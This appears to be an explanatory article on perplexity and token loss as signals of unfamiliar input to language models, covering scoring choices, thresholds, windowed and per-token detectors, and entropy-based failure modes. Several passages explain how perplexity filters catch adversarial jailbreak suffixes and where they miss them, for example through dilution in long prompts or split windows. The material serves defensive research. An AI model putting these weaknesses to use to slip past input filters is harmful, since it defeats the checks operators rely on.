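# Perplexity and token loss as signals that a language model's input is out of distribution

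## What do perplexity and token loss measure, and what counts as an unfamiliar input?

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicted a piece of text. People usually use it to compare models on the same text, where the model with the lowest perplexity predicted the text best. To detect unfamiliar inputs, an operator keeps one model fixed, computes the perplexity of each incoming text, and takes a high value as a sign that the text is out of distribution (OOD), meaning that it does not come from the same source as a stated reference body of text. Language models tend to become less reliable on such inputs, and an operator who notices one can decline to answer, ask a person, or collect more information first. The score takes little compute because a language model can calculate the necessary probabilities in a single pass over the text.

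### From next-token prediction to perplexity

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A chatbot writes by picking a token from such a list, adding it to the text and repeating. To score an existing text, a program looks up the probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position, using the true text up to that point as context.

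Token loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. In the example above, "all" would have a loss of 0.82 and "that" a loss of 2.53.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole text, but that product shrinks with every token, so a long ordinary paragraph would look less likely than a short odd one. Perplexity removes most of this length effect. It averages the token losses and then undoes the logarithm:

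`PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_before_t) )`

Here T is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and x_before_t is everything before it. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the same formula but limits it to models that work from left to right, since it has no clear meaning for models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91. The mean loss is 2.30, which does not show that the last token accounts for more than half of the total. The perplexity is the exponential of the mean, or 10. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step would also have a perplexity of 10, which is why Jurafsky and Martin describe perplexity as a weighted count of the possible next words.

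Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the point with a toy language of three words (red, green and blue). A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. Another model, trained on text that was mostly red, gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. It has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue" but would have a perplexity of 10 on five blues in a row. The first model would still have a perplexity of 3 on the five blues, because perplexity measures how well a particular model predicts a text. Jurafsky and Martin also report perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 for three simple models that used progressively more context, all tested on the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

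### Why a high score might indicate unfamiliar text

Training also uses token loss. The training program computes the loss on each true next token in a batch of text from a large corpus, averages these losses, and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average. After many rounds, the model has low loss on text like the corpus. The argument for detection is that text unlike the corpus should have high loss, so the operator picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind this argument, that the model is a reasonable model of its training data.

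The argument is plausible but incomplete. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the loss on some texts takes probability away from others, but training doesn't guarantee that every text an operator would call strange becomes less probable. Perplexity also combines the inherent unpredictability of a kind of text (its entropy) with the extra loss from the model's mismatch with it (the KL divergence).

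Researchers define OOD inputs relative to a source of text, rather than as any input that is new, because many harmless prompts are new word for word. People invent sentences all the time, and Jurafsky and Martin note that even the entire web is too small to give good counts of whole sentences. The definitions differ slightly between papers. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as OOD if its probability under the source of normal data falls below some small cut-off. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) defines it as OOD if it is not a sample from the training distribution.

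A text can be unfamiliar by one of these definitions and familiar by another. A collection of film reviews will contain a few bizarre ones that are improbable despite their origin, and a text from elsewhere may read exactly like a film review. Experiments usually define unfamiliar inputs by origin, because datasets come with names, but perplexity at best estimates probability. Some of the detector's measured errors will therefore come from this mismatch.

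### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Studies define "out of distribution" (OOD) relative to at least three different bodies of text, and a detector that works for one may be useless for another.

The broadest reference point for unfamiliarity is the pretraining corpus, the huge, mostly web-based collection of text from which a model first learns to predict tokens. Haller and colleagues used this sense when they asked whether a model's internal separation of true from false statements survives odd phrasing. Developers rarely release their training data, so the team used each statement's perplexity as a proxy for its distance from that data. They could check the proxy on OLMo, a model family whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. Across 12 averages from different versions of one true-or-false dataset, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the statements' six-token sequences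 occur in Dolma. This is decent support for using perplexity to compare batches of text but weak support for using it to judge a single prompt, because averaging over a batch removes noise that remains in a single prompt's perplexity.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised body of text, and many experiments treat everything outside that body as OOD. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles and counted articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* as OOD, although CNN news is not unusual for web text. Arora, Huang and He fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on the familiar dataset before computing any perplexities, so their scores were relative to that dataset. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution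 Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to safety monitoring, using perplexity to measure how far a test conversation departs from the training conversations.

The people who run a deployed system usually care whether an input resembles the traffic the system was built for. A Shakespeare sonnet would be very strange traffic for an assistant that takes hotel bookings, yet it probably appeared many times in a general-purpose model's pretraining data, and the model would predict it almost word for word. A message of room codes and dates might be routine for the hotel but rare on the web. The right reference is a sample of the system's own logs, which the operator has to update as use changes.

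An operator might use those logs only to choose the threshold, without changing the scoring model. This controls how many ordinary bookings trigger the alarm, but the score still doesn't measure how far an input is from hotel traffic, and the sonnet still doesn't trigger it.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that the training data for current chat models are often proprietary and that training has several phases, so it is unclear which distribution should count as normal. A claim that perplexity detects out-of-distribution inputs therefore means little unless it specifies the reference data.

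### New wording and new requests

Suppose someone types "Please write a knitting pattern for a scarf in which the stitches in each row show the prime factors of the row number." Very few people can ever have asked for this, but the wording is plain and most of the tokens are easy to predict from the ones before. Only "prime factors" is likely to cause a jump in loss. Now suppose someone else types "pls giv patern 4 scarf garter st 40 sts thx". Knitters constantly ask for plain scarf patterns, but the spelling would raise the loss at almost every token. The second message would probably have the higher perplexity, so by that measure it would be the less familiar one.

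Haller and colleagues raised the perplexity of simple statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos and stray punctuation, or by using the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated the statements, which makes true statements false and false ones true, but this left average perplexity unchanged.

Arora, Huang and He call the two kinds of novelty background shift and semantic shift. In a background shift, the style, genre or domain changes but the distinctions relevant to the task stay the same, as when a system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative starts to receive book reviews. In a semantic shift, the content relevant to the task changes, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. They acknowledge that real inputs often combine the two. Perplexity weights every token equally, whichever kind of shift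 the token reflects, so a request that is new in substance can still have low perplexity if few of its tokens are hard to predict. By contrast, adversarial suffixes are mostly unreadable strings that attackers optimise by machine and append to a request to defeat a model's refusals. Their wording is so strange that perplexity is an obvious signal to try for detecting them.

### How to judge a detector

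A detector flags an input when its score crosses a threshold, and each threshold produces two kinds of error. Recall is the share of inputs the detector should catch that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags. The counts below come from an invented test with 100 OOD prompts and 1,000 familiar ones.

| Flag if perplexity exceeds | OOD prompts flagged (of 100) | Familiar prompts flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False positive rate |
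|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95 | 200 | 95% | 20% |
| 60 | 80 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| 120 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 1% |

A higher threshold flags fewer familiar prompts but misses more OOD ones. How useful the detector is at the middle row's setting depends on how rare OOD prompts are. If one prompt in 1,000 is OOD, then 100,000 prompts include 100 OOD prompts and 99,900 familiar ones. The detector catches 80 of the OOD prompts and also flags about 5,000 familiar ones, so roughly one alarm in 63 is correct.

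To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random OOD text scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution texts score 20, 30 and 60, and two OOD texts score 40 and 90. The OOD text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that in-distribution texts tend to score higher than OOD ones. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, it includes performance at false positive rates that no operator would accept. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore have poor recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

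Figures "at 95%" are easy to misread because the 95% can refer to different rates. Hofmann and colleagues describe the common practice of setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar texts pass, which fixes the false positive rate at 5%, and reporting the share of OOD texts missed. Arora, Huang and He hold recall of OOD texts at 95% and report the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged. Both papers use scores for which a low value means OOD, the reverse of perplexity in its usual form.

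### The perplexity of the prompt and of the answer

The formula works on any text, including the model's own output. Prompt perplexity averages the losses on the user's tokens, while answer perplexity averages the losses on the model's output, with the prompt as context. Ren and colleagues tested answer perplexity as an OOD score. An operator can compute prompt perplexity before the model writes anything, and can use a separate scoring model to do it, but can compute answer perplexity only after the model has answered.

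The perplexity of a model's answer mainly reflects the model's confidence, since generation favours tokens the model gave high probability. It can therefore be low even when the input is strange. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a summariser on BBC articles, and it gave its summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. For CNN articles, it often output the line "All images are copyrighted", which is fluent but useless as a summary.

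Hallucination research also uses perplexity, to detect false answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses answer perplexity as a baseline on 1,319 multiple-choice commonsense questions, and treats low perplexity as a sign that the model is confident in its answer. Detecting false answers differs from OOD detection because a model can answer a familiar question incorrectly or an unfamiliar one correctly.

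Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that low perplexity does not guarantee a correct answer on a copying task. If a model of a common design can confidently copy a certain endless pattern at every length, it will copy some other long strings wrongly, even though the perplexity of the correct copy is almost as low. In experiments, they changed the final digit of strings of zeros to a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability the model gave that final one collapsed, but the perplexities of the original and altered strings converged because one badly predicted token among so many barely changes the average.

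## How is a whole prompt scored, and which choices change the result?

Two operators who filter prompts by perplexity can give the same prompt very different scores. Each has to choose a scoring model, the text before the prompt, a way of combining the token losses, and a threshold. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, comes with the scoring model.

### The scoring model

Chat training can change the score more than model size does. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) computed the perplexity of human-written Reddit comments given the earlier thread. They compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with their chat-trained versions.

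| Model | Perplexity under base version | Perplexity under chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 129.9 |

By comparison, doubling the Qwen2.5 base model from 7 to 14 billion parameters only lowered the perplexity from 14.7 to 12.9. Some of the gap between columns may come from the prompts, because the chat models also received instructions to continue as the user. But much of it plausibly comes from training on human feedback. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained this way put nearly all their next-token probability on a single token. If a chat model gives one word 97%, all the other reasonable words share the remaining 3%, and a person's text gets a high loss wherever it uses one of them.

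If chat training raises the score of every prompt, the operator can raise the threshold to match. It becomes a problem if it changes which prompts score highest, and the Reddit figures don't show whether it does. The choice of scoring model seems to matter little for detecting unreadable suffixes. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, perfectly separated prompts with such suffixes from prompts without them using any of eight scoring models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion.

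The protected model is the obvious choice for scoring if the operator wants to know what is unfamiliar to that model. Using it may also take little extra computation; *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a well-built filter might add none to normal serving. But an operator who uses a model through an API often can't score prompts with it, because many services return probabilities only for the tokens the model writes.

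- OpenAI's chat interface returns them for output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). An older interface also returned them for prompt tokens, eventually only with the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002. A developer forum post, *Deprecation notice*, lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both.
- For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, a user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that the interface returned no log probabilities at all, although it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash.
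- The hosting companies Together AI and DeepInfra serve many models, and both document log probabilities for generated tokens, the latter in DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities*.
- Amazon's Bedrock service returns them for prompt tokens as well, but the feature covers models that customers import themselves, as AWS's *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock* explains.
- Anyone who runs an open-weight model with the serving software vLLM can request them through a setting described in *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, a forum answer.

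Customers of closed models therefore usually need an outside scoring model. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter in its NeMo Guardrails library, specifies GPT-2 large. An outside model works with any protected model and can score a prompt before it reaches that model. However, GPT-2 is old and mostly English, so it may assign high perplexity to text that a newer protected model would predict well. NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on code and on languages other than English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, reports that replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 as the scoring model weakened detection in multilingual text and raised the overall false positive rate by about six percentage points.

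### The text before the prompt

The first token has nothing before it, so its loss depends on whether the program inserts a start token, a special marker for the beginning of a text. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) computed perplexity from the first token with a start token and from the second token without one. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found no consistent pattern among open models in whether developers train with a start token.

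Whether the average includes the first token matters most for short prompts. Suppose the first token has a loss of 10 and every other token a loss of 3. A 10-token prompt then has a perplexity of 40 with the first token included and 20 without it. For a 200-token prompt, the two figures are 21 and 20.

In a deployed chatbot, the user's message follows a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and chat template markers that show who is speaking. The scoring model can use all of this as context while the program averages only the losses on the user's tokens. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) computed perplexity this way. Averaging over the system prompt too would add hundreds of identical tokens to every request and make all the scores more alike. Similarly, when an assistant reads email, the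 Gemini filter scores only the retrieved message, which is the part an attacker could have written.

Context can also make the score better reflect how unusual an input is for the operator's application. A system prompt about hotel bookings should make room codes and dates easier to predict, though it would do little to raise the loss on a memorised sonnet.

### The tokeniser

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokeniser makes. For example, two models with different tokenisers might give a sentence the same probability, and therefore the same total loss of 36 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If one tokeniser splits the sentence into 12 tokens, the mean loss is 3 nats and the perplexity is 20.1. If the other splits it into 18, the mean loss is 2 nats and the perplexity is 7.4.

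Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

`bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (mean token loss / ln 2)`

The sentence gets 0.87 bits per byte under either tokeniser. The measure is only partly independent of the tokeniser, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. A larger vocabulary makes each token harder to guess but cuts the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the lowest bits per byte. Two tokenisers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per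 byte, about as much as the example sentence's whole score. An operator who changes the scoring model therefore can't keep the old threshold by converting it to bits per byte.

The choice of unit matters even with one fixed model, because strange text tends to break into more tokens. Common tokenisers give a string its own token only if it appeared often enough in their training data. *Broken-Token* (2025) flags encoded or enciphered prompts by their unusually low number of characters per token, without running a language model. Perplexity is based on the mean loss per token, so the extra tokens hide some of the strangeness. Suppose 60 bytes of enciphered text make 30 tokens with a total loss of 120 nats. Its mean loss per token is only a third higher than that of the 12-token version of the plain sentence (4 nats against 3), but its bits per byte are more than three times as high (2.89 against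 0.87).

### Combining the token losses

The sum of a prompt's token losses mostly measures its length, so perplexity uses the mean. But in a mean, the low losses of a long ordinary passage can mask the high losses of a short strange one, a problem called dilution. Windowed perplexity addresses this by taking the highest perplexity of any short stretch. The table compares the three scores on invented prompts.

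| Prompt | Total loss | Perplexity | Highest 10-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, loss 3 each | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 tokens, loss 3 each | 3,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 tokens with mean loss 3, then 20 with mean loss 9 | 420 | 67 | about 8,100 |
| 980 tokens with mean loss 3, then 20 with mean loss 9 | 3,120 | 23 | about 8,100 |
| 100 tokens, loss 4.5 each | 450 | 90 | 90 |

The sum ranks an ordinary 1,000-token report far above a short request with a strange tail. The mean shows the tail in a 100-token prompt but barely shows it in a 1,000-token one, and even less in a long conversation. The window detects the tail in both prompts but may miss the last prompt, which is moderately odd throughout. Ordinary prompts often contain a name, a web address or a line of code with a window perplexity well above 90, so a usable window threshold has to be higher than that.

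Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both a whole-prompt filter and one with 10-token windows, and found that the best window length depends on the length of the attack. *SCI-Defense* (2026) also uses 10-token windows, to stop a long product description from diluting the loss of a short adversarial string. Its windows don't overlap, so a string can be split between two of them. If a 10-token stretch with a mean loss of 9 falls half in one window and half in the next, and the surrounding tokens have a loss of 3, each window has a perplexity of only about 400. Overlapping windows fix this with little extra computation, since the program already has the token losses.

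Taking a maximum also makes the score depend on prompt length again. If each window of ordinary text has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt with 5 windows has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and one with 200 windows has an 18% chance. *Surprise Masking* (2026), a method for filtering private data, can rank each window against up to 32 neighbours on either side instead of using a fixed threshold. It then selects a token only if enough of the overlapping windows that cover it stand out from their neighbours.

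Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a running total instead of a window. At each position they take the model's next-token entropy, which is the average loss if the next token were drawn from the model's own probabilities. They subtract the median entropy on the system prompt, divide by a measure of the spread of those entropies, and add the result to the total. The total resets to zero whenever it would go negative and triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A long run of slightly raised values can trigger it even if no single window looks extreme. The method also locates the suffix better. With Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the alarms fell inside the suffix, against 17–46% for windowed perplexity. But it assumes that the entropies of ordinary messages resemble those of the system prompt, and random fluctuations can push the total higher in a longer prompt.

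### Labelling each token

Hu and colleagues avoid a fixed window length by labelling every token as normal or anomalous. Their method has four steps.

1. GPT-2 computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This is the token's probability if it is normal.
2. Every token also gets a probability for the case that it is anomalous. Attack strings have no simple distribution, so the method treats them as random draws from all printable tokens. With 50,000 such tokens, the loss under this assumption would be 10.8 for every token.
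3. The method assigns a cost to each possible sequence of labels. The cost is the sum of the losses under the chosen labels, plus a penalty λ for each place where neighbouring labels differ, plus an amount μ for each anomalous label. A negative μ makes the detector more suspicious.
4. An algorithm finds the cheapest sequence of labels. It works through the prompt once, keeping the lowest cost so far for each label of the current token, and then traces the best path back. The time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

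With the default settings of λ = 20 and μ = −1, and 50,000 printable tokens, labeling a token anomalous replaces its loss with a penalty of 9.8, and each label change adds 20. A single odd word with a loss of 15 in the middle of a sentence stays labeled normal, because marking it would lower the total by 5.2 but add 40 for two label changes. The method marks a 20-token tail with a mean loss of 12, because this lowers the total by about 44 and adds 20 for one label change. It misses a 5-token tail with the same mean loss, because marking it would lower the total by only 11. It also misses the 20-token tail in the table of invented prompts, whose mean loss of 9 is below 9.8, although a 10-token window shows that tail clearly.

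The probabilistic version uses the same objective but considers all label sequences, giving exponentially more weight to those with lower values. One forward and one backward pass give the probability that each token is anomalous and the probability that the prompt contains no anomalous tokens. For a plainly worded request for a plan to steal from a charity, the probability of no anomalous tokens was 0.99997. Adding a suffix reduced it to about 10⁻²⁷. The detector responds to the suffix, not to the harmfulness of the request. The first token's high loss caused false alarms, so both versions make its two probabilities equal to cancel the effect of that loss.

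The test set had 107 requests with suffixes from GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a common method for optimising them, and 107 plain requests. Both versions classified every prompt correctly. With default settings, the optimisation version found 98% of the suffix tokens, and 89% of the tokens it marked belonged to a suffix. Hu and colleagues then searched for the best λ and μ for each scoring model. The overlap between marked and true suffix tokens (their intersection divided by their union) reached 95% with the smallest GPT-2 and over 99% with the Llama 2 models. They don't mention using separate prompts for this search, so the tuned figures are probably optimistic.

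The perfect classification is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the task was to distinguish short, tidy English requests from the same kind of request followed by gibberish. The plain requests included no code, misspellings or other languages, which could have caused false alarms. Hu and colleagues say the method may need revision if attackers start to generate suffixes differently.

### Why short prompts give noisy scores

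When a prompt has only a few tokens, each one strongly affects the mean loss. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Replacing "good" with "bad" multiplied the perplexity by 1.7, while misspelling "good" multiplied it by almost 8.

If token losses varied independently with a standard deviation of 3, their mean over 4 tokens would have a standard error of 1.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean, so an error of 1.5 would multiply or divide it by 4.5. Over 100 tokens, the factor would be 1.35. Real token losses aren't independent, but perplexity still varies more for short prompts, so a single threshold will tend to flag too many of them. An operator can set separate thresholds for different lengths or skip the shortest prompts, as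 NVIDIA does by checking prefixes and suffixes only in texts of more than 20 words.

### Setting the threshold

An operator can set a threshold without having seen an attack. They score a sample of ordinary prompts from the system's logs exactly as the live filter will, then choose the value that the desired share of scores exceeds. For a false positive rate of 1% on 10,000 prompts, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. With sampling error, the true rate would be somewhere around 0.8–1.2%. With only 200 prompts, the threshold would depend on the two highest scores.

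Setting the threshold on benign text controls false alarms but doesn't measure recall. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) studied web pages rewritten to influence AI search and set a GPT-2 threshold using 120 benign documents. The filter then flagged 4.55% of 5,544 other benign documents but only 2.4% (15) of 616 manipulated ones.

The chosen rate also holds only while traffic resembles the sample. *SearchInject* (2026) set a limit of 0.5% for a different kind of detector and notes that the limit is not guaranteed to hold on new samples. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), a 5% target became 17.4% and 19.5% on average for two classifiers of images and text after transfer to new data. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity among a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so none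 of those requests triggered it, but some ordinary instructions from another collection did.

Some developers use attacks to set the threshold instead. NVIDIA's default for prefixes and suffixes is a perplexity of 1,845.65, the second-lowest value among 50 GCG prompts. According to the documentation, it catches 49 of the 50, but NVIDIA chose the threshold using those same prompts, so this result doesn't predict recall on new attacks. The reported false positive rate of 0.04% is more informative because it was measured on a separate collection of non-jailbreak prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues choose the threshold that maximises F1, which combines recall and the share of alarms that are correct, on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts. In real traffic, where attacks are much rarer, a far larger share of the alarms at that threshold would be false.

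## Why can unfamiliar text get a low perplexity?

Perplexity depends on both how well a model fits a kind of text and how predictable that text is. A prompt that repeats one word 500 times may resemble nothing in an operator's logs, but it has a low perplexity because a language model easily predicts each repeat after the first few. A list of booking references may be routine and still have a high perplexity, because nobody could predict the next reference.

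### Entropy and KL divergence

Suppose a source q produces a text x with probability q(x), and a model p gives that text the probability p(x). The model's total loss on the text splits into two parts:

`log 1/p(x) = log 1/q(x) + log q(x)/p(x)`

The first part is the loss of a perfect predictor, which would use the source's own probabilities. The second is the extra loss from using p instead. Averaging over texts from the source gives:

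`expected loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)`

H(q) is the entropy of the source, and KL(q‖p) is the KL divergence from the source to the model. The KL divergence is zero if the model matches the source and positive otherwise, so it measures how badly the model fits the source. The entropy measures only how unpredictable the source is. For texts of equal length, dividing every term by the number of tokens gives the same equation for the mean token loss.

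For example, a model of a language with only four symbols might give A, B, C and D probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their losses would then be 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits (the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2). The table shows the model's expected loss per symbol on five sources.

| Source | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected loss (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
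| Always A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All four equally often | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.8 |
| Always D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| A, B, C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.4 |

The first row is the familiar source, which the model matches exactly. The source that always produces A fits the model four times worse than the one that uses all four symbols equally, but it has less than half the perplexity. By this score, it looks more normal than the training data. A predictable source can also have a high perplexity. "Always D" is as regular as "always A" but has the highest perplexity in the table, because the model gives D a low probability every time.

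The last source never produces D and produces C twice as often instead. Since C and D have the same loss, no threshold on the loss can separate this source from the familiar one, however long the text. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that for almost any score a detector might use, some unfamiliar source exists on which the detector does no better than guessing, even if it uses the familiar source's exact probabilities. A claim that a detector works therefore has to specify the unfamiliar sources as well as the familiar one.

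Unfamiliar text gets a lower expected loss than familiar text when its lower entropy more than offsets its higher KL divergence. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, pointed out that this can happen even with a perfect model of the familiar data. The higher the entropy of the familiar text, the more mismatch can go unnoticed. For example, if a model perfectly fits familiar text with an entropy of 3 nats per token, a fully predictable source can have a KL divergence of almost 3 nats per token and still have a lower perplexity than the familiar text. More training on familiar text won't fix this, because it can lower that text's KL divergence but not its entropy.

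The equation describes averages, but a detector has to classify individual texts. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem connect the two with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average. Suppose the mean token loss is 1 nat lower on average for unfamiliar texts than for familiar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. Then in at least 92% of random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar text, the unfamiliar text has the lower loss, so a detector that flags high loss has an AUROC of at most 8%.

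A prompt's loss cannot be separated into entropy and KL divergence, the part that measures mismatch, from the prompt alone, because the same prompt could come from many sources. For example, "Two nights from Friday, please" could come from a guest or from a faulty program that sends nothing else. The model's loss on the message is the same in both cases, but some of it is entropy if a guest wrote the message, while all of it is KL divergence if the program sent it, because the program's output never varies.

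### Typical sets

A text can also be more probable than anything its source normally produces. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a model has these probabilities exactly right. Heads has a loss of 0.15 bits and tails a loss of 3.32 bits, so the expected loss is 0.47 bits per flip. A run of 100 heads has a loss of 0.15 bits per flip. It is the most probable sequence of 100 flips, over three billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts.

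All heads is rare because it is only one sequence, while about 17 trillion sequences have exactly ten tails. One of those comes up 13% of the time. The number of tails is between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time, which puts the loss between 0.31 and 0.63 bits per flip. In information theory, the typical set is the set of sequences whose mean loss is within a chosen margin of the entropy. As sequences get longer, nearly all the probability falls inside this set, even for a very small margin. For 1,000 flips, the chance of all heads is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

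Now suppose someone swaps in a two-headed coin. The new source has zero entropy and a KL divergence of 0.15 bits per flip, so the expected loss drops from 0.47 to 0.15. An alarm for high loss will never detect the swap, although anyone watching the coin would notice it within a few dozen flips.

### Repetition, boilerplate and copied text

Repeated text can be unusual as an input and still get a low perplexity, because most of its tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a prompt consists of one word repeated 500 times, and the first ten tokens have a loss of 6 nats each and the other 490 a loss of 0.05 each. The perplexity is 1.2, far below that of any normal request. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) reports that language models give high probability to repetitive strings with little meaning. Repetition has also caused text detectors to make errors in experiments.

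Copying can also lower the perplexity of text that isn't repetitive in itself, because language models predict a passage well if it appeared earlier in the prompt. Suppose a strange passage of 100 tokens has a mean loss of 4 nats, which gives a perplexity of 55. If the user pastes it a second time and the copy has a mean loss of 0.2, the perplexity of the whole prompt falls to 8. With five copies it falls to 2.6, even though all the strange text is still there. Windowed perplexity is less affected because the first copy still contains the same high-loss stretches.

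Boilerplate can get a low perplexity without any repetition within the prompt, because the model has seen it many times in training. The full text of a common software licence, like the sonnet sent to the hotel booking assistant, may be predictable at nearly every token. The windowed score wouldn't flag it either, because no stretch of the licence would have a high loss.

### Familiar text that is hard to predict

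The opposite error, a high perplexity for ordinary messages, can occur when the messages contain a lot of arbitrary information. Suppose the hotel gives each booking a random six-digit reference. Even a perfect predictor can only give each digit a probability of 1/10, so if each digit is a token, the perplexity of the reference is 10. If the tokeniser makes each group of three digits a single token, the perplexity is 1,000. In both cases, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predictor's is zero.

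Names have the same problem to a lesser degree. If each surname on a guest list were equally likely to be any of 5,000, it would add 8.5 nats of entropy, no matter how many guest lists the model had seen. Some surnames are more common than others, which lowers the figure but leaves most of the uncertainty. Fine-tuning the scoring model on the hotel's messages would teach it where names and references usually appear and what format they have, but not who will book next.

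### The discovery in image models

This problem became well known through image models, which assign probabilities to images much as language models do to text. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The mean loss was 3.46 bits per colour value on new CIFAR-10 images but 2.39 on the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise had a loss of 2.96 bits on new clothing pictures and 1.83 on handwritten digits.

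The failure occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a lower loss than house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) tested both directions with a model of the same general type. Using the loss to detect unfamiliar images gave an AUROC of 6.3% for house numbers after training on CIFAR-10, and 98.7% for CIFAR-10 after training on house numbers.

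Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The effect appeared in three types of model, persisted throughout training, and remained when they averaged five separately trained models. Images of a single flat colour had the lowest loss, at 0.59 bits, and making images greyer also lowered their loss. SVHN's house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they described SVHN as sitting inside CIFAR-10.

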